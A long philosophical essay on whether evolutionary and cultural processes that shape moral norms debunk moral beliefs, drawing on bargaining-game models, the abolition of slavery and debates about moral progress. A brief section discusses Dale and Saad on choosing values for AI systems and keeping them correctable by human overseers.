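Another way to avoid the difficulty, without imagining impossible situations, is to keep the basic moral truths fixed and change the facts they apply to. A process that tracked fairness would be more likely to produce a 7–3 split if the yellows had baked most of the cake. Learning in the basic demand game fails this test because the payoffs don't depend on who baked the cake. Cochran and O'Connor's agents often failed it too, even when they could reward effort.

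### The argument

1. Which norm a population learns depends on payoffs, starting points, learning rules and enforcement.
2. These factors do not depend on what is morally right, and they do not reliably go with it either.
3. So moral beliefs that people absorb from such norms, without independent support, are unwarranted.

The models of greens and yellows support the first premise. The second premise rules out both sensitivity and reliability, and the argument depends on ruling out both. If payoffs happened to favour just norms nearly everywhere, beliefs absorbed from those norms would mostly be true, and a defender of those beliefs could reasonably argue that this is enough.

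The argument also assumes that people take their moral beliefs from the norms around them, as Hume and Sugden thought they often do. The models cannot show this, because their agents have no moral beliefs. The conclusion applies only to beliefs that have no independent support, not to the norms themselves. Someone who believes in equal shares only because everyone around her shares equally is in the same position as the yellow who believes in 7–3.

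### Joyce and Street

Joyce and Sharon Street developed the best-known versions of the argument, which concern natural selection. In 2001, Joyce asked readers to imagine two worlds, one with real moral requirements and one without. He argued that natural selection would produce creatures who make moral judgements in both, because the judgements are useful whether or not they are true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* calls this feature of evolutionary explanations their truth-indifference. Joyce later argued that moral thinking comes from an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation, and that our moral beliefs lose their justification because we can explain them without supposing that any are true.

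Comparing two worlds may be too strict a test. Following Nozick, Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that we would also believe we have hands in a world with no physical objects, if something gave us the same experiences. A fairer test is whether we would still hold a particular moral belief if that belief alone were false. Joyce's later work focuses on this test.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism, both about morality and about value in general. Her starting premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants than those who did not. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that they should kill the offspring of other males, and our considered moral judgements would probably be different too.

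Realists then have to say how selection's influence on our values is related to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, letting selection shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and leaving the boat to the wind and tides, and we would arrive only by a fluke. If there is a relation, realists have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. Ancestors who failed to notice a predator got eaten, but it is unclear how failing to notice an independent moral truth would have harmed them. A simpler explanation, which Street calls the adaptive link account, is that people who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so had more surviving children. This explanation works equally well whether the judgement is true or false.

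The tracking account has particular trouble with tendencies that we think are mistaken. Street's example is the deep human tendency to see a person's membership of an out-group as a reason to treat them worse. On the adaptive link account, people with this tendency directed their help towards relatives and others likely to return it. Realists who reject the tendency cannot explain it by saying that our ancestors noticed a truth. They could, however, use tracking to explain some moral beliefs and something else for the rest. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking relation all fail, and that it is less implausible than most people have assumed.

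Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Street instead keeps the beliefs and rejects realism, because she finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken.

### When the selection is cultural

Street says that a similar dilemma could be built on any kind of causal influence on our values, provided that the influence is extensive and that there is a better scientific explanation of it than that it tracks moral truth. Social learning plausibly meets both conditions for many beliefs about who owes what to whom. The models provide the rival explanation, since none of their learning rules refers to fairness. *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking* also finds reason to doubt that cultural evolution tracks moral truth.

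Culture also shapes more specific beliefs than genes do. Street thinks that people inherit vague tendencies rather than full moral judgements, such as the judgement that we ought to help those who help us. Most of the variation in people's moral judgements probably comes from culture and upbringing. A genetic tendency to favour one's own group may have helped the Jim Crow right-of-way rule take hold, but people had to learn the rule itself.

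Clarke-Doane and Baras defend Modal Security, the principle that evidence can undermine a belief only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. They argue that the usual evolutionary story gives us no such reason. If basic moral truths are necessary and evolution was bound to give us certain moral beliefs, then neither the truths nor the beliefs could easily have been different, so the beliefs, if true, may well be safe. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, reply that principles of this kind are either too strong, because they rule out clear cases of undermining, or too weak to stop the debunking argument.

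The cultural argument doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it gives a direct reason to doubt safety. The yellow who thinks yellows deserve more could easily have grown up in a population where chance had favoured greens, and she would then have thought greens deserve more. The two beliefs cannot both be true of groups that are alike in every relevant way. We can't rerun human evolution to see whether our values would come out the same, but Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis ran hawk-dove many times with shuffled cards, and one colour came to dominate in nearly every session. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that we have reason to doubt safety if the causes of our beliefs could easily have been different. They also quote Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, who argue that cultural group selection has given societies different moral systems that solve the same problem of keeping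 a society working.

This reason is weaker where different populations tend to learn the same norm. Agents without tags usually learn equal division, so someone who thinks that indistinguishable strangers should share equally could not so easily have come to think otherwise. To undermine that belief, a debunker has to rely on insensitivity, so the dispute about necessary truths does matter here.

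Genetic selection favours whatever increases reproduction, but cultural selection can favour anything that people want, fear or admire. A norm may spread because powerful people impose it, and Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* to the role of power in the spread of prosocial norms. But people's moral opinions can also affect which norms they copy and enforce. If people sometimes recognise injustice, their opinions can move cultural selection towards moral truth in a way that selection for reproduction alone does not. Cofnas concludes that genes and culture evolving together could track mind-independent moral truth, but probably did not.

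### If moral facts are facts about welfare

Some naturalists reject the second premise because they think moral facts are facts about welfare or cooperation. (Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, Peter Railton, and Joshua Cohen have developed related views.) Payoffs often consist partly of welfare, so if welfare makes norms right, the forces that select norms depend on moral truth.

Street replies that naturalists still have to find out *which* natural facts are the moral ones. They do so by relying on their firmest moral judgements, such as that Hitler was depraved, and selection has influenced those judgements too. The dilemma therefore applies again to how anyone identified the right natural facts. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) reports that Timothy Williamson, in his 2025 book, answers Street's criticism of such naturalists and holds that we know many mind-independent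 truths about what we ought to do. Clarke-Doane objects that even if Williamson is right, knowing such facts would not settle what to do.

Even if the naturalists are right about what moral facts are, learners respond mainly to their own payoffs. Those payoffs are a good enough guide when everyone's interests coincide. Collisions harm every driver, so a population of drivers is likely to learn a rule that prevents them, and the second premise is probably false of such rules. But a yellow keeps demanding 7 because she benefits from it, however badly the greens do. If a norm's rightness depends on how everyone fares, or on how fairly they share, her payoff is a poor guide to it. The debunking argument is therefore much stronger for norms that divide advantages between people than for norms that only coordinate them.

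### Third-factor replies

David Enoch, a realist, accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that realists must explain how we could know the truths they believe in. He uses a third factor to connect our moral beliefs to moral truths, rather than claiming that the truths caused the beliefs. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushes creatures to value whatever helps them survive. Their values will then tend to agree with the moral truth, because the fact that something promotes survival explains both why they value it and why it is good.

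Erik Wielenberg's version concerns rights. A creature needs a fairly sophisticated mind to believe that it has rights, and on Wielenberg's view any creature with such a mind has them. The same mental capacities explain both the belief and its truth, so nobody who believes that she has rights can be mistaken.

Critics object that these replies assume what is in dispute. The claims that survival is good and that minds of a certain kind give their owners rights are moral beliefs, and selection would have given us such beliefs whether or not they were true. Someone who had taken the baobab pill could argue in the same way that the pill must be reliable, because baobabs are native to Australia and the pill made her believe that they are.

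Enoch can answer that he is explaining a correlation, not trying to convert a sceptic. Similarly, nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without looking at anything. He adds that people make many moral mistakes, so the correlation is modest and a modest explanation will do. His explanation still leaves one coincidence, that what selection favours happens to be good, but he thinks this is easier to accept than a separate coincidence for each of our moral beliefs. His reply is a fair defence against the charge of circularity, but a critic may still find the remaining coincidence suspicious.

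In the cultural case, the third factor would have to be something like mutual benefit. Norms spread when they help people avoid wasteful clashes, and avoiding waste is good. This can explain why learned norms are better than the fractious state. But mutual benefit does not favour either of two equally efficient norms, so it gives the yellow no reason to think that 7–3 is the fair one. A third-factor reply would support her belief only if it identified something that makes just norms more likely to emerge than equally efficient unjust ones.

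### Correcting norms by reasoning

People have reflected on their inherited values for thousands of years, and this reflection might have corrected for the influence of selection, much as sailors steer by compass to correct for the wind.

Street agrees that reflection has greatly influenced our values, but doubts that it could have corrected them in this way. We can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, together with ordinary facts. If nearly all of our starting judgements are contaminated, she argues, then the judgements we use to correct the others are contaminated too.

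Her reply is less convincing when a particular norm has contaminated our judgements. The yellow has learned to share equally with other yellows and to take more from greens. She can ask what difference between yellows and greens justifies this, and she may find only the tag. She can also visit a town where greens take 7 and hear people defend it just as confidently. To do this she needs some judgements that did not come from the 7–3 norm, but culture can have shaped those too.

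But consistency alone does not determine which belief the yellow should change. She could start sharing equally with greens, or decide that equal sharing was only ever a convenience. People are also good at finding differences that suit them, so she may persuade herself that greens need less. If she finds a good argument for equal division, her new belief has independent support, and the debunking argument's conclusion no longer applies to it. The objection therefore limits the scope of the debunking argument but does not refute it.

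### Does the argument undermine too much?

Some arguments treat a belief as suspect when its usefulness explains why we hold it. Clarke-Doane contends in *Debunking Arguments* that if this kind of genealogical debunking undermines our moral beliefs, it also undermines our mathematical ones. People may think mathematics is different because mistakes in arithmetic can be fatal, but Clarke-Doane thinks they see this contrast partly because they confuse arithmetic truths with logical ones. If two bears walk into a cave and one comes out, for example, it is dangerous not to believe that one is still inside. But logic can express that truth in terms of bears and caves alone, without mentioning numbers as objects.

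The problem may extend to reasons for belief. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, sets out a common response to Street. If her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street agrees that her dilemma extends to reasons for belief, so a debunker who follows her has to explain why the principle behind debunking, that we should not trust beliefs from sources that do not track the truth, still holds.

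The cultural version can avoid most of this trouble by being selective. Dale and Saad distinguish global debunking arguments, which target all the values in a domain, from local ones, which target particular values such as egoism, retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. They think global arguments are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to revise most of our beliefs. A local argument about norms would target beliefs whose opposites people could easily have learned in the same circumstances. The belief that members of one colour group should always give way is an obvious target, unlike the belief that agony is bad for the person who suffers it. But a selective debunker still needs a reason to trust the moral beliefs she does not target.

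### What a constructivist can accept

Constructivists can accept that payoffs, accidents and enforcement decide which norms a population learns. On the view Street uses as her example, a judgement about what a person has reason to do is true if it would survive that person weighing all their evaluative judgements against one another. Selection and culture gave the person their starting attitudes, and moral truth depends on those attitudes, so it is no coincidence that the attitudes and the truth overlap.

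This view still leaves room for error. Street's example is a man who thinks that someone's being in an out-group is a reason to treat them worse. He is mistaken if that judgement would not survive scrutiny in light of his other judgements. A yellow may be mistaken about greens in the same way, even if every other yellow agrees with her. But if her attitudes all fitted together and supported the 7–3 norm, she would not be mistaken on this view. A constructivist who finds that unacceptable can require people to reason without knowing their own tag, which makes the accident that favoured yellows irrelevant, but must then explain why those are the right conditions for reasoning.

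Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism gives complete protection from debunking. Constructivists claim that moral truth depends on attitudes, but this claim is itself supposed to be true independently of anyone's attitudes, so a debunker can ask whether we came to believe it in a reliable way. Facts about origins can also count directly against a moral belief. In their example, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief after reflecting with full information about its evolutionary origin. On a simple constructivist view, evidence of that origin is evidence that the belief is *false*. Similarly, if greens and yellows would stop thinking the 7–3 split is fair once they learned that it began with an accident, a constructivist can conclude that it is not fair.

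### Choosing values for AI systems

Dale and Saad apply debunking to the choice of values for AI systems. Many technical proposals assume that these systems should act on human preferences. If people have some of those preferences only because evolution favoured them, a system that satisfies them may copy moral mistakes. Dale and Saad imagine that humans turn out to be biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. This origin would debunk a decision to ignore the preferences of digital minds.

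A global debunking argument would cause a deeper problem, because nobody could then say which values to choose. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help, because the argument would also apply to the moral judgement that the system *should* follow it.

Dale and Saad think it is better for an AI system to revise its values too little than too much, and they do not conclude that it should discard every value with a suspicious origin. Almost any powerful system could become dangerous by responding badly to debunking arguments, although responding well would not make an already dangerous system safe. They also want human overseers to be able to correct a system's mistakes.

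Dale and Saad tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. A debunking argument that persuades one member to abandon a value will probably not persuade them all, and without enough agreement the parliament does nothing. In their example, the members are three copies of one language model, one trained to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a defender of common-sense morality. They also suggest varying the members' architecture and training data. They accept that the approach is much less appealing where waiting is dangerous, as in motorway driving. A parliament that needs near-unanimity would also rarely vote to change an existing norm, including an unjust one.

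## The argument that moral truth shapes which norms survive

Debunkers argue that the forces that determine which norms a population learns neither depend on what is right nor reliably go with it. A number of philosophers disagree. Unjust norms hurt people, who tend to resist them, so a norm's injustice might help to end it. It might also matter that people can recognise injustice, or that those who understand morality cooperate better. Much of the debate concerns the abolition of slavery, because hardly anyone now doubts that slavery was unjust and historians know a good deal about how it ended.

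### Cohen's argument about slavery

Cohen (1997), in *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, took his title from Martin Luther King's line that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends towards justice. He defended a narrower claim, that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Slavery conflicted sharply with the basic interests of enslaved people in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
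2. This conflict reflected their lack of power, and it made slavery unjust, because they could never have reasonably agreed to such terms if they had been free and informed.
3. The same conflict made slavery less viable, or harder to keep going.
4. Calling slavery unjust tells us something about why it ended that the conflict of interests alone does not.
5. So the injustice of slavery helped to end it.

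Enslaved people's resistance supports the first premise, which would be false if they had been content, as slaveholders liked to claim. The historian Christopher Brown, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that enslaved people did whatever they could to stop being slaves. They ran away, founded free communities in the backcountry and sometimes killed the families that held them, although they could lose an arm or an ear as punishment. The revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 overthrew what was then the wealthiest slave colony in the Americas.

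Blake (2012), reviewing Cohen's later collection *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, writes that the conflict of interests weakened slavery in two ways. Enslaved people resisted, which was expensive for slaveholders, and other people came to oppose slavery on moral grounds. The claim that injustice explains anything beyond these facts is more contested.

### Did the injustice do any of the work?

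*Moral Explanations* defines a moral explanation as one that uses moral terms to explain an event, and gives a claim like Cohen's as an example. A sceptic may think that the moral terms add nothing to the explanation. Someone who thought slavery was just could still accept that it ended because enslaved people suffered and resisted and some outsiders took their side.

Cohen has a good reply to the objection that the suffering of enslaved people, rather than the injustice of slavery, helped end it, if that injustice consisted in what slavery did to people who had no power to refuse. The objection would then be like saying that heat cannot melt ice because moving molecules do. The end of slavery also does well on the test of tracking that keeps basic moral truths fixed and changes the facts they apply to. If slavery had harmed the interests of the enslaved less, it would have been less unjust,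 and they would have resisted it less. But the reply assumes that such treatment is unjust and cannot prove it, since an error theorist could accept the whole history and still say that nothing is unjust.

It is also unclear what injustice adds to the explanation beyond a conflict of interests. Abolition conflicted with the interests of slaveholders, and in the United States they fought a war over it. If a conflict of interests is enough to make an arrangement fragile, abolition should have been fragile too. The difference may be that people who had nothing to gain could listen to both sides and conclude that the enslaved had the better complaint. Injustice would then help explain which side found allies. That would support Cohen's fourth premise, but only if enough of the allies joined for that reason.

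Lewry and Lombrozo, in *Ethical Explanations*, asked 220 Americans to rate explanations of a social change, such as the abolition of slavery or women gaining the vote. On a scale from 1 to 7, explanations like "because slavery is morally wrong" averaged 3.9, compared with 2.7 for circular ones, and explanations that cited historical facts scored highest. People who believed in moral progress or objective moral truth tended to rate the moral explanations somewhat higher, but not explanations like "because people came to believe owning slaves was morally wrong". So people seem to distinguish the claim that injustice caused a change from the claim that beliefs about injustice caused it, but their ratings are not evidence about what ended slavery.

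### Discontent as feedback

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes a general mechanism that would cover Cohen's case. He identifies moral rightness with what is rational from a social point of view, which is roughly what people would approve of if they counted everyone's interests equally and had full and vivid information. A society that neglects a group's interests risks unrest. If the group mobilises, it presses the society to give those interests more weight, which moves norms closer to what is socially rational.

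Railton uses a collapsed roof to show how a fact about what *ought* to be the case can explain what happens. The roof fell in because the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight, not two by six, to hold so much snow. The explanation works because snow brings down roofs that fall short of the standard. Railton argues that unrest acts in a similar way on societies that fall short of a moral standard.

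The process can start before anybody thinks the society is unjust. People whose interests it neglects may become alienated or lose morale, and the authorities may find it harder to get things done. These effects can then help explain why people come to believe the society is unjust. If this is right, the debunking argument is wrong to suppose that the belief is independent of the facts that would make it true.

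The mechanism should work best where nearly everybody has similar interests and can harm others, and Railton thinks that prohibitions on aggression, theft and promise-breaking bear this out. He expects it to work worst where power is very unequal, and mentions slavery, caste and gender. His theory therefore gives us the least reason to trust norms that favour one group over another. The people such a norm hurts may be too scattered or frightened to act, or may have learned to want no more than they get. Children and future generations cannot mobilise at all, so their interests influence norms only if other people care about them.

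Railton therefore claims very little about the overall direction of history. He thinks one could expect at most "an uneven secular trend" towards including groups that can mobilise, and that in some circumstances even the long-run trend could go the other way. He points out that plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

### How resilient is injustice?

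Blake thinks that injustice is more resilient than Cohen allows, because people are good at persuading themselves that justice, properly understood, supports what they already have. He regards economic inequality in the United States as unjust, yet many Americans who are worse off because of it vote against reducing it. In his view, we may learn almost nothing about how long an institution will last from knowing that it is unjust.

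He also doubts that slavery disappeared as completely as its legal abolition suggests. After federal troops withdrew from the South, many of slavery's repugnant features returned under Jim Crow. Brown adds that even during slavery, freed people were never quite safe, because others could identify them by skin colour. Skin colour remained available as a tag after abolition, which made it easier to build another institution on it.

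The demand game can help make the disagreement about resilience more precise. Suppose yellows take the larger share from greens, and each side considers asking for 5. A green who asks for 5 risks losing the small share she would otherwise get, while a yellow who asks for 5 gives up the difference between 5 and her larger share.

| Norm (yellows–greens) | Greens ask for 5 if this share of yellows would accept | Yellows settle for 5 if this share of greens ask for it |
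|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | More than 80% | More than 17% |
| 7–3 | More than 60% | More than 29% |
| 9–1 | More than 20% | More than 44% |

The harsher the norm, the less greens lose by resisting it, which fits Cohen and Railton. But yellows have more to lose, so they hold out longer, which fits Blake. Terror can also cancel the greens' greater readiness to resist. If a green whose demand fails suffers an added punishment worth 5, resisting the 9–1 norm benefits her only if more than 60% of yellows accept, the same threshold as under the 7–3 norm without punishment.

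In this game, random errors also favour equal division in the very long run. But this tendency comes from the payoffs, whether or not equal shares are just, and it may be too slow to matter. The discontent that Cohen and Railton describe can change a norm much faster, because discontented people defy it on purpose.

### Was abolition a matter of luck?

Cohen claims only that injustice contributed to the end of slavery, which doesn't require abolition to have been inevitable. But if abolition depended mostly on accidents, injustice's contribution may have been small. Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely". In another interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he would not call the later spread of abolition unlikely, but thought slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

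His main reason is that slavery was thriving. The British movement against the slave trade began in the late 1780s, when the trade was at its height, and Brown knows of no slaveholding society that gave up slavery simply because its members had tired of it. This counts against the premise that slavery was hard to sustain, at least if we measure viability by profit. A profitable institution can still be vulnerable to revolts or political attack, but then we need to know why the attack came when it did.

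The discovery that slavery was wrong cannot explain why the movement to abolish it began when it did. According to Brown, almost every spiritual and ethical system had already described slavery as in some way against nature. People justified particular forms of it or accepted that this was how the world worked. Before the eighteenth century, people challenged particular practices, but there was no movement to abolish slavery everywhere. Many Britons who learned about the Atlantic slave trade were horrified but did nothing.

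Brown thinks the American Revolution helped turn this discomfort into politics. Once the political elite had divided over America, it became useful to accuse somebody else, so American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. The people who then organised against the trade had other aims too. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his early twenties and hoped to make his name. Quakers had first given up slaveholding partly to reinforce what made them distinctive. Few abolitionists asked enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all expected them to keep working once they were free.

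Britain then used its power to spread abolition. Brown believes that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, and that Portugal, France and the Netherlands gave up their slave trades under British diplomatic or military pressure.

Most of this evidence is compatible with Cohen's claim. Chance events may have set off the campaign against slavery, but the campaign also needed a wrong to object to. Brown observes that people can't blame someone unless there is something blameworthy, and critics in London tried to embarrass the Americans over slavery rather than over an innocent practice such as growing wheat. Clarkson's ambition also needed a cause that other people would admire. The injustice of slavery therefore probably did help to end it, but only when combined with a political quarrel and the strongest navy in the world. Slavery had been unjust for thousands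 of years before that combination occurred, so its injustice was a poor guide to when it would end.

### The trend towards liberal values

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Michael Huemer bases his argument on a much larger change: over the last few centuries, slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the exclusion of women from voting have lost support in many parts of the world. He sees this as a trend towards liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He argues that if moral opinions merely drifted, as fashions do, opinions on such different issues would be unlikely to keep moving in directions that fit together so well.

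Huemer argues that liberal values spread because they are true. On his account, people can see moral truths by intuition, although bias often prevents them from doing so. A few people overcome some of the biases of their time and persuade others. The next generation then grows up with fewer biases and can correct more of those that remain.

Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a blog dialogue, objects that the West spent five hundred years colonising before its recent decolonisation. One character asks whether a Huemer living in 1750 would have concluded that history was heading towards colonialism, and that colonialism was therefore right. Huemer can answer that colonialism fitted badly with other values that were spreading. Even so, how impressive a trend looks today may depend a good deal on the starting date we choose.

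Nathan Cofnas accepts the trend towards liberal values but explains it differently in *A Debunking Explanation for Moral Progress* (2020). He argues that many people favour these values because they stand to gain from them. He adds that prosperous societies become better at suppressing violence, and that people who feel safe empathise more easily. Cofnas argues that neither process tracks moral truth, since evolution gave us empathy for unrelated reasons.

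Marcus Arvan replied in 2021 that this explanation works only against kinds of realism on which moral truths are entirely independent of what people want. Some philosophers think that moral truths are facts about what it is rational for self-interested people to agree on. If they are right, people who adopt liberal values out of rational self-interest may be tracking moral truth. Cofnas and Arvan can therefore agree about the history but disagree about whether people were tracking moral truth, since that depends on what moral truth is. The reply is less helpful to the greens, however, because yellows who rationally pursue their own interests will keep demanding 7.

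Jeroen Hopster (2020) thinks the historical evidence favours anti-realism. Societies that trade with one another and use the same technology face similar problems, so it is unsurprising that they arrive at similar norms. People also learn from disasters such as wars, and they can become more consistent without discovering any independent truth. Hopster's explanation has more parts than Huemer's, which has only one, but social change usually has many causes. Brown's point about British power is a further problem for Huemer. If dozens of countries abolished slavery because of Britain, together they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens.

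In *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, Leffler (2024) uses moral progress to argue against non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are not natural facts. Progress suggests that people's moral attitudes depend on contingent social and psychological factors. If these factors are unrelated to the non-natural facts, they are unlikely to lead people to moral knowledge. If they are related, non-naturalists need to explain how, and Leffler doubts that any good explanation of progress will fit their view. Cohen and Railton can avoid this problem because, on their views, the facts that make slavery wrong also cause people to resist it.

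### Moral beliefs that help people to cooperate

In *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser argue that moral facts are partly facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. On this view, true moral beliefs guide people somewhat as an accurate map does. A trader who understands why broken promises ruin a partnership can keep partners in situations nobody prepared her for. If others notice her success and copy her, her beliefs spread partly because they are true.

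This directly answers Street, who found it unclear how failing to notice an independent moral truth would have harmed our ancestors. On this view, moral truth is not independent in Street's sense, and an ancestor who misjudged what cooperation required could have lost partners. But Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality, because moral thinking has many sources, some of them unrelated to truth.

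Accurate beliefs about how to cooperate can also lead people to follow an unjust norm. Under the 7–3 norm, a green who understands how to keep trading with yellows will ask for 3. Sterelny and Fraser could say that the norm is wrong because it does not support cooperation on fair terms. They would then need to show that people who recognise this fare better than people who don't, but a green who acts on it when other greens don't will fare worse.

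Philip Kitcher explains moral progress without assuming that there is a moral truth for people to discover. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a social technology that people first developed to deal with conflicts in small groups. Progress means solving problems, much as medicine progresses by curing diseases without aiming at a perfect state of health. Moral truths, on his view, are roughly the rules that people would keep however long they went on making progressive changes. Because truth in this sense depends on progress, the survival of a good norm is no evidence that a prior moral truth helped it survive.

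Whether a society makes progress in this sense depends on whose problems count. The 7–3 norm solves the problem of wasteful clashes, but the greens still have a problem that the yellows can ignore. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher argues that reform is hard because the powerful don't listen to the people an arrangement hurts, and because those people may have come to accept their place. He therefore wants well-informed discussions in which everyone affected looks for a solution they can all live with. Learning by payoffs doesn't involve such discussions.

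### Favourable conditions and setbacks

Some reforms grant moral standing to people a society had excluded. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think people can develop this kind of inclusive morality, but mainly under favourable conditions. Where people face scarcity, disease or attack, or believe they do, they tend to exclude outsiders. Inclusive norms can therefore spread widely and still collapse if conditions get worse, or if leaders persuade people that outsiders threaten them.

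Injustice can also make the evidence against it harder to see. *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell 2018) explains that when a society keeps a group out of education and confines it to menial work, the group's members have little chance to show their abilities. Everyday experience then seems to confirm that they are inferior. Citing Elizabeth Anderson on the biases of those who benefit from injustice, the book adds that inequality can also disable sympathy. Its example is a letter, quoted by Tocqueville, from an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France. She writes as a loving grandmother, then casually mentions that a local tax protest ended with its leader broken on the wheel and thirteen others hanged, and approves of the example this set.

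A society may therefore need to reduce an injustice somewhat before most of its members can see how bad it is. This makes progress and stagnation partly self-sustaining, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral truth steadily draws people towards it. Buchanan and Powell regard their account of progress as provisional because earlier generations were also confident about morality and often wrong.

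Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) is more optimistic. He argues that social change is "biased in favor of moral improvement", although he offers no guarantees and does not think history has a final goal. As societies grow, they tend to include more people in cooperation. Scientific findings discredit prejudices about groups, and people who try new ways of living show that old restrictions were unnecessary. Institutions then preserve these gains, so later generations do not have to start again.

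But Sauer is an anti-realist and does not think moral facts explain this. Huemer starts from the premise that societies disagreed and then converged, whereas Sauer thinks the evidence shows they agreed on the basic values all along. If so, realists have no convergence to explain. Underlying agreement would also help explain how reformers persuade people, since they could appeal to values their opponents already hold.

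Sauer's claim that change favours improvement depends on a standard of improvement, and the colonialist of 1750 would have applied a different one. Anyone who finds a direction in moral history faces the same problem. If we judge the past by values that it produced, history will tend to look like progress towards the present.

### Separating the explanations

Power, prosperity and the tracking of moral truth can all produce the same reforms, so we cannot tell from a list of reforms which of them caused them. But the three explanations make different predictions about which societies will change and whom the changes will help.

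| What drives change | What historians should then find |
|---|---|
| Random drift | Societies without contact move in different directions, and reversals are as common as advances |
| Power | Norms spread from dominant states whatever their content, and retreat when those states decline |
| Prosperity | Norms become more inclusive as people grow richer and safer, and less so in slumps and wars |
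| Organised discontent | Norms change where the people they hurt can mobilise, and other groups stay unprotected |
| Recognition of injustice | People give things up for groups that cannot fight back, in poor societies as well as rich ones |

Abolition fits several rows of the table. British power explains much of its spread, but nobody reintroduced legal slavery when that power declined. This is some evidence that power isn't the whole explanation, though an entrenched norm can outlast whatever put it in place. The effect of prosperity is hard to separate from the other explanations, because Huemer's trend coincides with the greatest growth in wealth in history. Societies that grew rich without contact with liberal ones, or became liberal while poor, would be the most informative, but there may be very few.

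It is also hard to establish what persuaded people. Rehren and Blunden, in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), examine the popular view that progress often happens because many people reason their way to better moral beliefs. They conclude that we have no idea whether reasoning causes progress, either directly or indirectly. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues instead that the main cause is change in social, economic and epistemic conditions, although such change is closely linked to changes in belief. No historical study since then appears to have settled the matter.

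The treatment of animals may provide a clearer test, because animals cannot organise. Brown thinks that most people already know that eating them is cruel and unnecessary, but do it because everyone else does. If he is right about the cruelty, and societies gave up meat while it was still cheap and popular, it would be hard to explain the change without saying that people recognised an injustice. It would be easy to do so if societies waited until factories could make a cheaper substitute that tasted the same.

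## Judging norms by standards from outside the process

Whether the end of slavery or the spread of liberal values counts as progress depends on the standard used to judge improvement. External evaluation means judging a norm by a standard that does not depend on whether the norm emerged or whether people accept it. The argument "Both sides did the same work, so neither should get more" meets this condition because it gives the same answer under any custom. "We have always divided it this way" does not, since the answer would be different if another custom had taken hold.

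An insider can judge a norm by an outside standard. A green who complains that yellows take 7 for no good reason is evaluating the norm externally, even though she grew up under it and follows it every day. She doesn't need what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere, a perspective free of anybody's particular interests and upbringing. External evaluation also doesn't entitle outsiders to intervene. A visitor may correctly judge a village's marriage customs unjust and still have no right to stop them, perhaps because her interference would make things worse.

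### Four standards for dividing ten units

Greens and yellows who bargain over 10 units can end up with an equity norm, a discriminatory norm or a fractious state in which many bargains fail.

| | Equity norm | Discriminatory norm | Fractious state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens get | 5 | 3 | 3 on average |
| Yellows get | 5 | 7 | 3 on average |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Smaller share | 5 | 3 | 3 |

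A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, can condemn the fractious state. But she has no reason to prefer 5–5 to 7–3 if the units measure welfare. If the units are loaves of bread, she probably has one, because an extra loaf matters more to someone who has few. Suppose that n loaves give a person √n units of welfare. Equal division then produces a total of about 4.47 units, compared with about 4.38 for the 7–3 split. This gives her a reason to prefer equal division, but a green who gets three loaves would complain about getting the smaller share rather than about the 0.09 units lost from the total.

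A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Moving from the fractious state to either norm passes this test. Moving from 7–3 to 5–5 fails because yellows lose 2, and the reverse move fails because greens do. So whichever norm is in force, the test rules out switching to the other. Anyone who requires reforms to pass it must oppose ending almost any privilege unless those who lose the privilege are compensated. Here, greens would have to give yellows the 2 units they had just gained.

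John Rawls gave priority to the worst off. Applied to norms, this becomes maximin, the rule of choosing the norm under which the smallest share is largest. Maximin favours equity, but it ranks the discriminatory norm and the fractious state equally because greens get 3 in both. The tie would occur with other demands too, since everyone in a fractious state gets the low demand on average, and the disadvantaged group gets the same amount under the discriminatory norm.

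One could break the tie by looking at the better-off group, which would favour the discriminatory norm. But Rawls allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, and this one does nothing for the greens. (He meant his principles for the main institutions of a society, so applying them to single bargains is only a rough use of them.)

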